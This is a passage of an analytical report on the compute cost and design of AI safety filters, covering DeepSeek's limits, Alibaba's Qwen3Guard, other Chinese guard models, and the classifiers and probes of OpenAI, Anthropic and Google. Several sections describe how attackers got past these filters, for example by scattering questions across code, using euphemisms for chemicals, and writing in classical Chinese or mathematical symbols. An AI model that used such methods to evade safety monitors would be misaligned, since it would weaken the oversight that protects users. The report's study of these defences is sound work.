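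This difference matters during a shortage because DeepSeek's limits push people from the app towards the API. The notice on closed conversations suggested exporting the history and continuing in another app. 第一财经 pointed out that the API was the only option left, though a less convenient one, for anyone who wanted to continue a very long conversation with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had just made the move easier by releasing, along with the new functions, the code for a simple chat program that runs on the API and can import old conversations. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026), a guide for users whose conversations had closed, includes this program among the ways to move. People who set it up for themselves would get only the default checks unless they or the program selected the high level.

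The average protection on DeepSeek's service could therefore fall during a shortage even if the company never weakened a filter. The number of people involved is probably small, since most users of a free chat app won't set up an API account. Those who do are more likely to be continuing a novel or a long role-play than looking for dangerous information. Determined attackers could already use the API before the limits, or download DeepSeek's models and run them without a filter.

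The new safety check is also some evidence that DeepSeek was not cutting safeguards to save chips, since a company doing so would be unlikely to offer the check to every API customer two days before telling free users that it lacked computing power. But DeepSeek may have planned the release long before, and the offer doesn't show how thoroughly it was checking the free app's traffic. Journalists covering the November limits reported on quotas, outages and angry reviews. They did not report repeating the tests of January 2025, so there is no public record of whether the app still withdrew the same answers.

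### Missing disclosures and a test in May 2026

Stanford CRFM's transparency report of December 2025 found that DeepSeek disclosed little about safeguards in its products. It credited DeepSeek with explaining that it filters hate speech, pornography, violence and spam out of its training data, but that filtering happens before a model goes into service, so a shortage of serving capacity can't affect it. DeepSeek's API reference for the V4 models has more detail on safeguards that run with the service, but no figures for how often the safety check blocks something.

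In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine) found that the safeguards on DeepSeek's official API failed against adversarial prompts. That result doesn't show that DeepSeek had weakened them to save computing power, because no comparable measurement of the same safeguards exists from before the shortage.

The filter in DeepSeek's app may also never have covered the API traffic that Struppek and colleagues tested. They ran their test six months before DeepSeek offered API customers the optional safety check, so only the company's default checks, if any, could have screened the prompts. They describe the failure as a weakness of the model's built-in safeguards, meaning the refusals it learned in training, and weakening those would not have freed any chips.

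## Alibaba's Qwen3Guard

In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released guard models far smaller than the reviewer in DeepSeek's published filter, which uses 37 billion parameters for every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a whole prompt or answer and writes a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token of an answer as the main model generates it.

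Both versions come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest needs about 13 times as much computation per token as the smallest. The Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use them commercially, so a lab short of chips could install one without training its own.

### Gen's written verdict

Gen is a Qwen3 language model further trained to classify text. Each request contains a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and reply instructions. Gen writes one line with the safety level and another with the harm categories. When it checks an answer, it adds a third line on whether the main model refused. The verdict takes perhaps a dozen tokens, far fewer than the analysis DeepSeek requires from V3.

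Qwen3Guard checks both prompts and answers for eight categories of content: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth category, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. As written, it is narrower than DeepSeek's rule that answers must comply with local policies.

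The team trained Gen on more than 1.19 million examples, many of them written by other language models. It paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that Gen wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models that hadn't yet been safety-trained to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Their safety labels had an F1 score above 90 against a small set of human judgements.

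### Strict and loose modes

Gen and Stream classify content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Content is controversial if some services would allow it and others would block it. To find controversial examples, the team split its training data in half. It trained a strict guard and a lenient guard on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial when the strict and lenient guards disagreed.

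An operator can choose to treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The guard does the same computation in either mode, so switching from strict to loose would free no chips for a lab that is short of them.

Whether strict or loose mode scores higher depends on how strict the test's policy is. On prompts from Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the 8B Gen model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation test, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

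Zhao and colleagues calculate averages using the better mode for each test set, which gives the guard higher scores than it would get in a single mode. The 8B Gen model averages 90.0 on English prompts this way, but only about 86 in either mode alone, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier guard with seven billion parameters. An operator that knows its own policy can pick the mode that suits it, so the higher figure has some meaning, but a service with mixed traffic shouldn't expect to reach it. The choice matters less for English answers, where the average is 83.9 with the better mode for each test set and 83.6 in strict mode alone.

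Qwen3Guard performs much worse on Chinese politics in loose mode than in strict mode. On the Qwen team's own test of politically sensitive prompts, the 8B Gen model scores 88.6 in strict mode and 72.3 in loose mode. Seven guards from other developers, including Meta, Google and Nvidia, score between 5.7 and 48.3. Some of this lead is expected, because the Qwen team wrote both the test and the policy that its guard learned. Even so, a Chinese lab that needs to filter political content could not simply install one of the foreign guards.

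### How Stream labels each token

Stream is also a Qwen3 model, but it doesn't generate text. The team attached two classification heads to its last layer. Each head is a small set of weights that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each label. One head classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies the answer.

For each token, the last layer produces a row of numbers, *h*. The head multiplies *h* by a matrix of learned weights and rescales the result:

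*x* = LayerNorm(*W*<sub>pre</sub> *h*)

It then computes two sets of probabilities from *x*, one for the safety level and one for the category of harm:

*y*<sub>risk</sub> = Softmax(*W*<sub>risk</sub> *x*)  and  *y*<sub>cat</sub> = Softmax(*W*<sub>cat</sub> *x*)

Softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Stream's heads need very little arithmetic compared with the model beneath them. They read the guard's internal state, whereas activation probes read the main model's, so Stream still needs a complete second model.

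The service sends the prompt to Stream and the main model at the same time. Stream classifies the prompt after reading its last token, and the service can then interrupt the main model. Users don't wait for the check, but the main model may have done some work on a prompt that the service then blocks. If the conversation continues, Stream labels each new token of the answer as it arrives.

Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. This reduces false alarms, which are more likely in long answers because the guard judges every token. If it misjudged one harmless token in 1,000, at random, and a single token were enough to flag an answer, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of being flagged. Requiring two in a row would cut that to about 0.1%. The actual benefit is probably much smaller, because neighbouring tokens share almost the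 same context and real mistakes therefore tend to cluster.

### Labels for training Stream

To train Stream, the team needed to know where in an answer the harm begins, but its data had only one label per answer. Marking tokens by hand is slow, and people often disagree about where the harm starts, so the team found the starting point automatically, in two steps.

The Qwen team first cut each answer off after every token and had a range of language models write several continuations from each point. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged each completed answer. If at least 85% of the completions from a token were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for where the harm began. The team chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human judgements in a pilot.

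This step alone would place the start of the harm too early, because a harmless opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" may lead to harmful continuations almost every time. The team therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judge the text so far without guessing what would follow. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harm. The team gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole answer, and labeled the earlier ones safe.

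All this takes a lot of computation, but the lab does it before deploying the guard, so it doesn't reduce serving capacity. However, Stream probably inherits some of Gen's mistakes, because Gen judged the continuations.

### The cost of rereading

Gen can also check an answer while the main model is still writing it, but the simplest way to do this rereads the same tokens many times. Suppose Gen checks a 1,024-token answer after every 32 tokens and reuses nothing from earlier checks. It reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on up to 1,024, for a total of 16,896 tokens over 32 checks. Stream reads each token once, so Gen reads 16.5 times as much. With *n* checks the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so it rises to 32.5 for an answer twice as long.

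Zhao and colleagues timed the same arrangement, with Gen rereading everything at each 32-token step. Stream's total time rose almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while Gen's rose much faster, as the arithmetic predicts. They gave the times relative to Gen's first check, not in milliseconds, and didn't say which chips they used, so the test doesn't show how many chips either version would occupy.

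Gen could also be more efficient than this comparison suggests. If the server kept Gen's intermediate results, Gen would reread only its reply instructions, which come after the conversation. These take about 100 tokens each time, so Gen would read about 4,200 tokens in total, roughly four times as many as Stream. It would also have to write 32 short verdicts. If the lab accepted a single check at the end, Gen would read the answer only once, as Stream does.

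Token counts also understate the capacity Stream uses, because it processes tokens one at a time, about as inefficiently as the main model generates them. Serving many conversations at once helps, and an operator could probably pass tokens to Stream in small groups, though alarms would then come slightly later. Stream also has to store intermediate results for every answer in progress. A single Gen check at the end may therefore use less serving capacity than Stream, but it can't stop a harmful answer early.

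Either version is small enough to fit on one GPU. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, a guide to running the model with that popular open-source serving program, describes a single-GPU setup that handles texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The number of GPUs a busy service would need depends on its traffic.

### Accuracy by size

Zhao and colleagues tested every size of both versions on the same data. The table gives each model's average F1 score, using the better of the strict and loose modes for each test set. The multilingual prompts come from RTP-LX, a test in about 40 languages, and the multilingual answers come from a 17-language test made for PolyGuard.

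| Test | Gen 8B | Gen 4B | Gen 0.6B | Stream 8B | Stream 4B | Stream 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 86.3 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 81.6 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 64.4 |
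| Multilingual answers | 77.6 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 70.6 |

The 4B models do almost as well as the 8B models, and sometimes slightly better. A lab could halve the guard's computation by using a 4B model, with hardly any loss in these scores except on multilingual prompts. Moving from the 8B Gen model to the 0.6B one saves over 90% of the computation and loses 1.9 points on English answers, but 10.2 on multilingual prompts.

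Streaming lowers the scores because the guard has to classify each token before the rest of the answer is generated. Zhao and colleagues put the average loss at about two points. That estimate is fair for the two larger sizes, but the smallest loses 10.4 points on multilingual prompts when it switches from Gen to Stream. In strict mode, the smallest Stream model scores 91.1 on the English part of that test but averages 61.5 on the 30 less common languages. If a Chinese lab saved serving capacity by installing this model, users writing in those languages would lose the most protection.

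These averages don't show whether a smaller guard misses more harmful content or raises more false alarms. The test sets also contain a much higher proportion of unsafe text than ordinary traffic, where most messages are harmless, so a larger share of alarms would be false in a real service.

### How soon Stream raises an alarm

To test Stream's speed, the team asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer. The team dropped the answers they disagreed on, which left 813 and probably made the test easier. In almost 86% of these, Stream's first alarm fell in the marked sentence. The rest could be early alarms, late alarms or misses.

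Reasoning models are harder to check because their chains of thought are long and loosely organised. In a test on another 569 examples, each with a chain of thought and a final answer, Stream caught the harmful content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of them. The two results use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much harder reasoning text is to check. But in about a third of these examples the guard took longer or missed the content, and a user watching the text appear could have read a good deal of it. A service could delay the text in a buffer, as SentGuard does, but a one-sentence buffer wouldn't be enough for those cases.

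### The same guard in training

Gen can also make a service safer without running on live traffic. Zhao and colleagues used its verdicts as rewards while training a small chat model, Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded safety alone, the model refused 96.6% of the test requests in its normal mode, without a chain of thought. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, training raised the share of safe responses from 47.5% to 86.5%, as judged by a larger Qwen model, and cut refusals from 12.9% to 5.3%.

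Alibaba also tried Stream as a live safeguard on the original chat model. When Stream raised an alarm, the system deleted the latest text and had the model try again, up to five times. This raised the share of safe responses to 85.7%, almost exactly as much as the training did, but it required running a 4B guard beside a 4B chat model, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens per answer because of the rewriting. When the chat model wrote out its reasoning first, the share of safe responses was 72.0% with the live safeguard and 83.4% with the training.

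For a lab short of serving capacity, these results favour training the main model over running a live filter. However, training lowered the model's reasoning-mode score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2. A live filter is also easier to update when attackers find a new trick, because the lab doesn't have to retrain its main model.

### Where Alibaba uses it

Alibaba sells checks based on Qwen3Guard to other companies. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard*, the English version of the announcement, describes the company's AI Guardrails service as "powered by Qwen3Guard technology". According to the documentation for Model Studio, the platform through which developers call Qwen models, Alibaba Cloud offers separate checks on input and output, and recommends the ones based on Qwen3Guard over an older set. For its Qwen-Max models it uses a "pro" check, which resembles a cascade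 because in some cases it also calls a further language model.

Developers have to activate the service, authorise it and request it in each call to the model. If the check finds a problem, they receive an error instead of the answer. They can turn off most of the labels, which cover topics such as weapons and religion, but not the ones that Alibaba Cloud calls "red-line control tags".

In its Chinese announcement, the Qwen team suggested using Gen to label training data and Stream to protect online services, but Alibaba Cloud also sells Gen for live checks. According to the March 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*, the 4B Gen model costs $8 per 10,000 calls, regardless of text length. Customers who want to write their own rules can use a general-purpose model instead. Qwen3 Flash costs $8 per 10,000 segments of up to 3,000 characters, and Qwen3 Plus costs $16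 for the same number.

Alibaba Cloud charges more for newer reviewing models. *Pricing for detection Agent* lists prices in China from 20 yuan per 10,000 segments with the old Flash model to 100 yuan with Qwen3.6 Plus. These prices include an unknown profit margin, so they are only a loose guide to how much computation each model uses.

Customers pay for each type of check separately, which gives them a reason to use fewer. According to the current version of Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*, only the check for content such as pornography, violence and politics is on by default. The check for prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules is optional, and the company advises customers who don't need it to switch it off to avoid the charge. Model Studio customers also pay for at least 1,000 tokens per check, so short messages cost the most per token.

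Some customers run the guard themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* explains how to place the smallest Gen model in front of a customer's own model and combine it with a keyword list. The customer can adjust the guard's sensitivity. The customer also pays for the chips directly, and the guide recommends shutting the guard down when it is no longer needed.

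Large customers can also reserve capacity for checks. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of billing for dedicated instances* lists a plan at 50,000 yuan a month, plus usage fees, for at least 20 checks a second on texts of up to 300 characters. Other customers can't use this capacity, so a surge in their traffic shouldn't slow the checks. The company doesn't say whether these instances run Qwen3Guard.

Qwen3Guard also has users outside Alibaba's cloud. Mozilla.ai, for example, supports it in a library that lets developers switch between guards, and the library's documentation has a separate page for *Qwen3Guard-Stream*. Neither the technical report nor the cloud documentation describes the filter in Alibaba's own Qwen chat app, which may be one of these guards, a larger private model or something else.

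### Chinese guards since Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team doesn't seem to have released a successor by August 2026. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark published that month, lists guard models, and every Qwen3Guard entry dates from 2025. It also lists two newer guards built on Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard.

Another team at Alibaba designed YuFeng-XGuard to give its verdict in the first token it writes (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *YuFeng-XGuard*). An operator can stop the model there or let it explain the verdict, which uses more computation but may help a human reviewer. The model has versions with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and operators can add rules to the 8B version without retraining it.

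The smaller version performs almost as well as the 8B version, which the team trained it to imitate. It averages 82.5 on prompts and 84.8 on answers, compared with 82.8 and 85.7 for the 8B version. On prompts in other languages the gap is 3.1 points, far smaller than the gap between the smallest and largest Gen models. If these results hold in live traffic, a lab could use the smaller version and lose very little protection.

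In the same tests on prompts, Qwen3Guard's smallest Gen model averages 76.2 at best, and its largest 78.1. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's lead comes from two of the ten test sets. One measures needless refusals, and the other, S-Eval, was a main source of YuFeng-XGuard's training data. Without those two, the lead falls from 6.3 points to 2.1 for the small models and from 4.7 to 0.8 for the large ones.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a guard gives better verdicts when it writes an explanation first, as DeepSeek requires V3 to do. After ordinary training, writing the explanation first lowered the score by 0.2 to 2.3 points in all eight comparisons. Further training with rewards for correct verdicts removed most of this disadvantage and made explanations helpful in some tests. V3 is much larger and may benefit more, but for a small guard the extra writing seems a poor use of scarce chips.

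Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, tried to get the benefit of reasoning without generating it at run time. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B guard partly on written reasoning about what a user intends, much of it produced by Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Once deployed, the guard outputs only labels for intent, category and safety level. It averaged 88.6 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 85.2 for the 8B Qwen3Guard, and used about half the computation per token. Liu and colleagues chose the tests and were trying to beat Qwen3Guard, so another team might find a smaller lead.

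The Chinese security company Sangfor deployed a still smaller guard on 30 March 2026, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). The model has 1.7 billion parameters and is also built on Qwen3. Between April and June, Sangfor found attacks that got past it, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese or disguised in mathematical symbols. The guard also missed some subjects that its training hadn't covered, such as gambling and false claims about territorial sovereignty. Sangfor responded with six new versions, each trained on one more of these threats. All six use the same 1.7-billion-parameter base, so the added coverage didn't require a larger model.

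## The running costs OpenAI and Anthropic have published

DeepSeek and Alibaba have described how their filters work, but no Chinese lab seems to have published how much of its serving capacity it uses for filtering. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published are the best public guide to how much computing power a large chat service uses for safeguards, although the two companies measure different things and Anthropic has changed its baseline more than once.

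### OpenAI's 16%

OpenAI gave its figure in October 2025, when it released two guard models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as public versions of an approach the company uses internally in a tool called Safety Reasoner. Most classifiers learn a policy from thousands of labelled examples, whereas Safety Reasoner reads the written policy with the content and reasons about both before giving a verdict. OpenAI can therefore change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but each verdict takes more computation.

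OpenAI uses a cascade to reduce the number of messages Safety Reasoner has to judge. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the messages that touch on the subject, and only those go to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI sets the small classifiers to miss as little as possible, even if they pass on many harmless messages. DeepSeek's keyword list does a similar job, but a trained classifier can recognise a subject even when the message contains no listed word. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict and the company can still step in afterwards.

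Safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some OpenAI launches. The share is probably highest at launch, because OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies, uses a lot of compute to apply them, and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. OpenAI didn't name the launches, but they may include image or video products, where Safety Reasoner checks the output in steps during generation.

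OpenAI didn't define "total compute" either. If it means everything needed to serve the product, and the main model used the other 84%, the overhead was 16/84, or about 19% of the main model's computation. The 16% figure appears to leave out the small first-stage classifiers, since they don't do any reasoning.

The extra computation improved accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. Safety Reasoner did so 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the larger open model, 43.6% for the smaller one and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On ToxicChat, a public test, all four had F1 scores between 79 and 82.

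OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can beat the open models, which reason directly from the policy. A lab that already has such examples might get better results from a filter that uses much less capacity. Reasoning is most useful when a risk is new and nobody has collected examples yet.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's filters have the narrower purpose of stopping jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. They used language models to generate training examples from it, then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

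The prototype held up well against attack, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical. For the next version, the researchers built the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model they were protecting. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of running Sonnet by 23.7%.

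Sharma and colleagues estimated that figure from Anthropic's API prices. They took 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, averaging 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and calculated what the main model and the classifiers would cost at those prices. The prices include a profit margin, so the cost ratio may differ from the ratio of chip time. The estimate also assumes that the output classifier checks each answer once, after it is finished, although the classifier is designed to work while the main model is writing.

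The input classifier did about 97% of the reading, so nearly all of the overhead came from reading long prompts a second time. A chat service with short questions and long answers would have lower overhead with the same classifiers, because the main model would generate more text while the classifiers only read.

These assumptions also imply that removing the output classifier would save very little compute. Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of the prototype separately on attacks from their bug-bounty programme. With safety training alone, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Removing the output classifier would therefore have let through four times as many of these attacks.

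### Reusing the main model's reading

The main model has to process the prompt anyway, so a classifier could reuse the results instead of processing the prompt again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested this approach.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The researchers retrained a copy of the last layer to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The copy and the original last layer use the same output from the lower layers, so the model computes it only once. The original last layer stays as it was, so the model's answers don't change. The researchers put this classifier's overhead at 4.25%, and it did slightly better than a separate language model with an overhead of about 25%. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear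 improvement.

Linear probes had an even lower overhead, assumed to be 0.1%. A linear probe multiplies each number in the main model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The simplest version averaged over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changed the average. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which had an overhead of 0.6%.

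A better version keeps a running average of the scores. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the score of token *t*, the running average is

*E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 *s*<sub>t</sub> + 0.5 *E*<sub>t−1</sub>

and the probe's verdict depends on the highest value that *E* reaches. One token with a score of 1 among tokens with a score of 0 raises it to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875, however long the prompt is. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead somewhere between 2% and 9%.

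The overheads for the retrained layer and the probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The classifiers also checked only prompts, and only for biological weapons. Most importantly, no one attacked them directly, since the red-teamers whose prompts appear in the test had been trying to get past other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that probes could do relatively worse against someone targeting them.

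### The system of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic developed it in three steps, the first of which made the filter more expensive to run.

Attackers had found two ways around the separate input and output classifiers. They could scatter a harmful question across a harmless-looking text, such as a computer program, and have the model put it together. They could also have the model use innocent terms for dangerous things, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. It more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but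 needed 50% more computation.

The second step was a cascade of two language models. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of exchanges to it. The cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, though much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient serving. The first model still had to process every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. In the last step, the researchers replaced the first model with a probe.

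The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
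| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences between the last three systems could easily be due to chance. Still, the system that needs the least compute shows no sign of being the weakest. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions.

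In the final system, the probe reads the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict then depends on both scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Each *z* is a raw score, before conversion to a probability, and a higher score means more suspicion. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

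Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to show how little computation the probe takes. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with four billion parameters uses about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. Almost all of the cascade's computation therefore goes to the exchanges that reach the second stage.

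The probe has to score every token, but its training examples, like those for Qwen3Guard-Stream, had one label for the whole exchange. Anthropic's researchers gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most suspicious, rather than locating the start of the harm. The probe was therefore penalized little for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Without these two changes, the probe missed more attacks.

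### What the later percentages measure

The 3.5 in the table means that the system uses 3.5% as much computation as the earlier separate input and output classifiers, a reduction of about 29-fold. It is not a percentage of the main model's computation. The 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier.

Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a compute overhead of roughly 1% relative to the main model "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The system was guarding Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, so the percentage there would presumably be higher, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

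Taking 3.5% of the first system's 23.7% gives about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. This is only a rough check, because the earlier system in the 2026 comparison used a smaller output classifier than the one behind the 23.7%.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The test was a shadow deployment, in which a filter normally labels real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged roughly one in 110 of those exchanges.

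Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. But the 0.38-point figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of the first system, says the increase was not statistically significant. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% measured on live traffic for the earlier classifiers, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

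All these systems look for a few kinds of weapons information, which hardly any ordinary users ask about. A filter that also covered politics, pornography, fraud and self-harm would probably send more than 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the probe sent 20% instead, the overhead would rise almost in proportion, from roughly 1% to nearly 4%, which is still far below 23.7%.

### Probes in service at Google

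Google has also deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a probe backed up by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The system relies on the probe's score when it is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Flash.

They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts helps but costs more than ten times as much. They avoided that cost with a probe that scores each prompt by its most suspicious tokens instead of averaging over all of them. None of their methods did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to the filter.

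### Chinese work on probes

Two Chinese companies have also published probe designs. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-million-parameter probe from Alibaba. The probe keeps a small memory of how suspicious the answer has looked so far and updates it with each token. In the paper's tests, it added less than half a millisecond per token, and training it for the small model Qwen3-8B took about an hour with 9,000 examples.

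Ant Group's release is closer to something other labs could install. Its *SingProbe Technical Report* (August 2026) comes with probes for 29 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu's GLM, and code that runs them inside vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. Ant Group measured the delay on its own model, Ling-3.0-flash, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and up to 32 requests at once. The probe increased the time per token by 0.18% to 0.45%. When it also ran while the model processed the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by about 1% to 2%.

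These are percentages of the main model's response time, so they cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 23.7%, which is based on price. They also cover only the probe, with no second stage.

The probe was about as accurate as the best separate guards. On eight sets of answers, its average F1 score was 87.3, compared with 86.0 for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode. On prompts it scored 86.7, slightly below the larger YuFeng-XGuard at 87.1. Ant Group also trained a probe on the same data using its own version of Anthropic's method, which scored 86.5 on answers. A lab could therefore get most of the benefit from methods that are already public.

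Neither company has published results from live customer traffic. Ant Group's researchers describe Kelp as an industrial system, which suggests Alibaba may use it in a product, but the Kelp paper reports only laboratory tests. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot don't seem to have said publicly whether they use probes.

### What a lab short of chips would need

All three labs train and serve their own models, so they have the access to internal states that a probe requires, unlike a company that only calls someone else's model through an API. Training data is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's 2025 study used about 70,000 prompts for biological weapons alone, all of them synthetic and half of them harmful. A lab can reuse the same examples when it replaces its main model and has to retrain the probe.

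The lab also has to change the software that serves its main model, and mistakes in that change can undo the protection. During Anthropic's first bug-bounty programme, an error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Ant Group's code should make this work easier. Its supported model families are listed as including DeepSeek and GLM but not Moonshot's Kimi, so Moonshot would have to adapt the method on its own.

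*COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a rival type of filter, points out that a probe, unlike a separate input filter, can't screen a prompt before the main model starts reading it. By the time the probe flags a prompt, the lab has already used computing capacity to read at least some of it. But most prompts are harmless and the main model has to read them anyway, so a lab short of chips would usually still save capacity by using the probe.

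## What a guard model would take from DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek has published enough about its servers for an outsider to estimate the running cost of its filter, which it has not disclosed. In March 2025, it released an overview of the system that ran V3 and R1. The overview gives traffic and server counts for the 24 hours starting at noon Beijing time on 27 February, shortly after the company had resumed selling API credit.

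### One day of traffic

Over those 24 hours, V3 and R1 used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278. Each server holds eight Nvidia H800 chips. Users of the app, the website and the API sent 608 billion input tokens and received 168 billion output tokens. The system had intermediate results saved on disk from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%), so it could skip most of the processing for those tokens.

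DeepSeek also reported that a server assigned to reading took in an average of 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, and a server assigned to writing generated 14,800. At those speeds, reading the day's input would take 95 servers running around the clock, and writing the output would take 131. The total of about 226 agrees with DeepSeek's server count, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

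Excluding cached tokens, a server processed about 32,200 input tokens a second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the equivalent figure per chip, 4,026 tokens a second. Outside developers have since run DeepSeek's model faster. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server, though in a test on H100 chips rather than in a live service.

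### A guard that reads every token

Everything from here to the end of the next part is an estimate. It is based on a guard model that reads every input and output token once and generates almost no text.

The day's traffic was 608 + 168 = 776 billion tokens, or about 8.98 million a second. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads. A guard with four billion parameters therefore needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 71.9 quadrillion a second for all the traffic.

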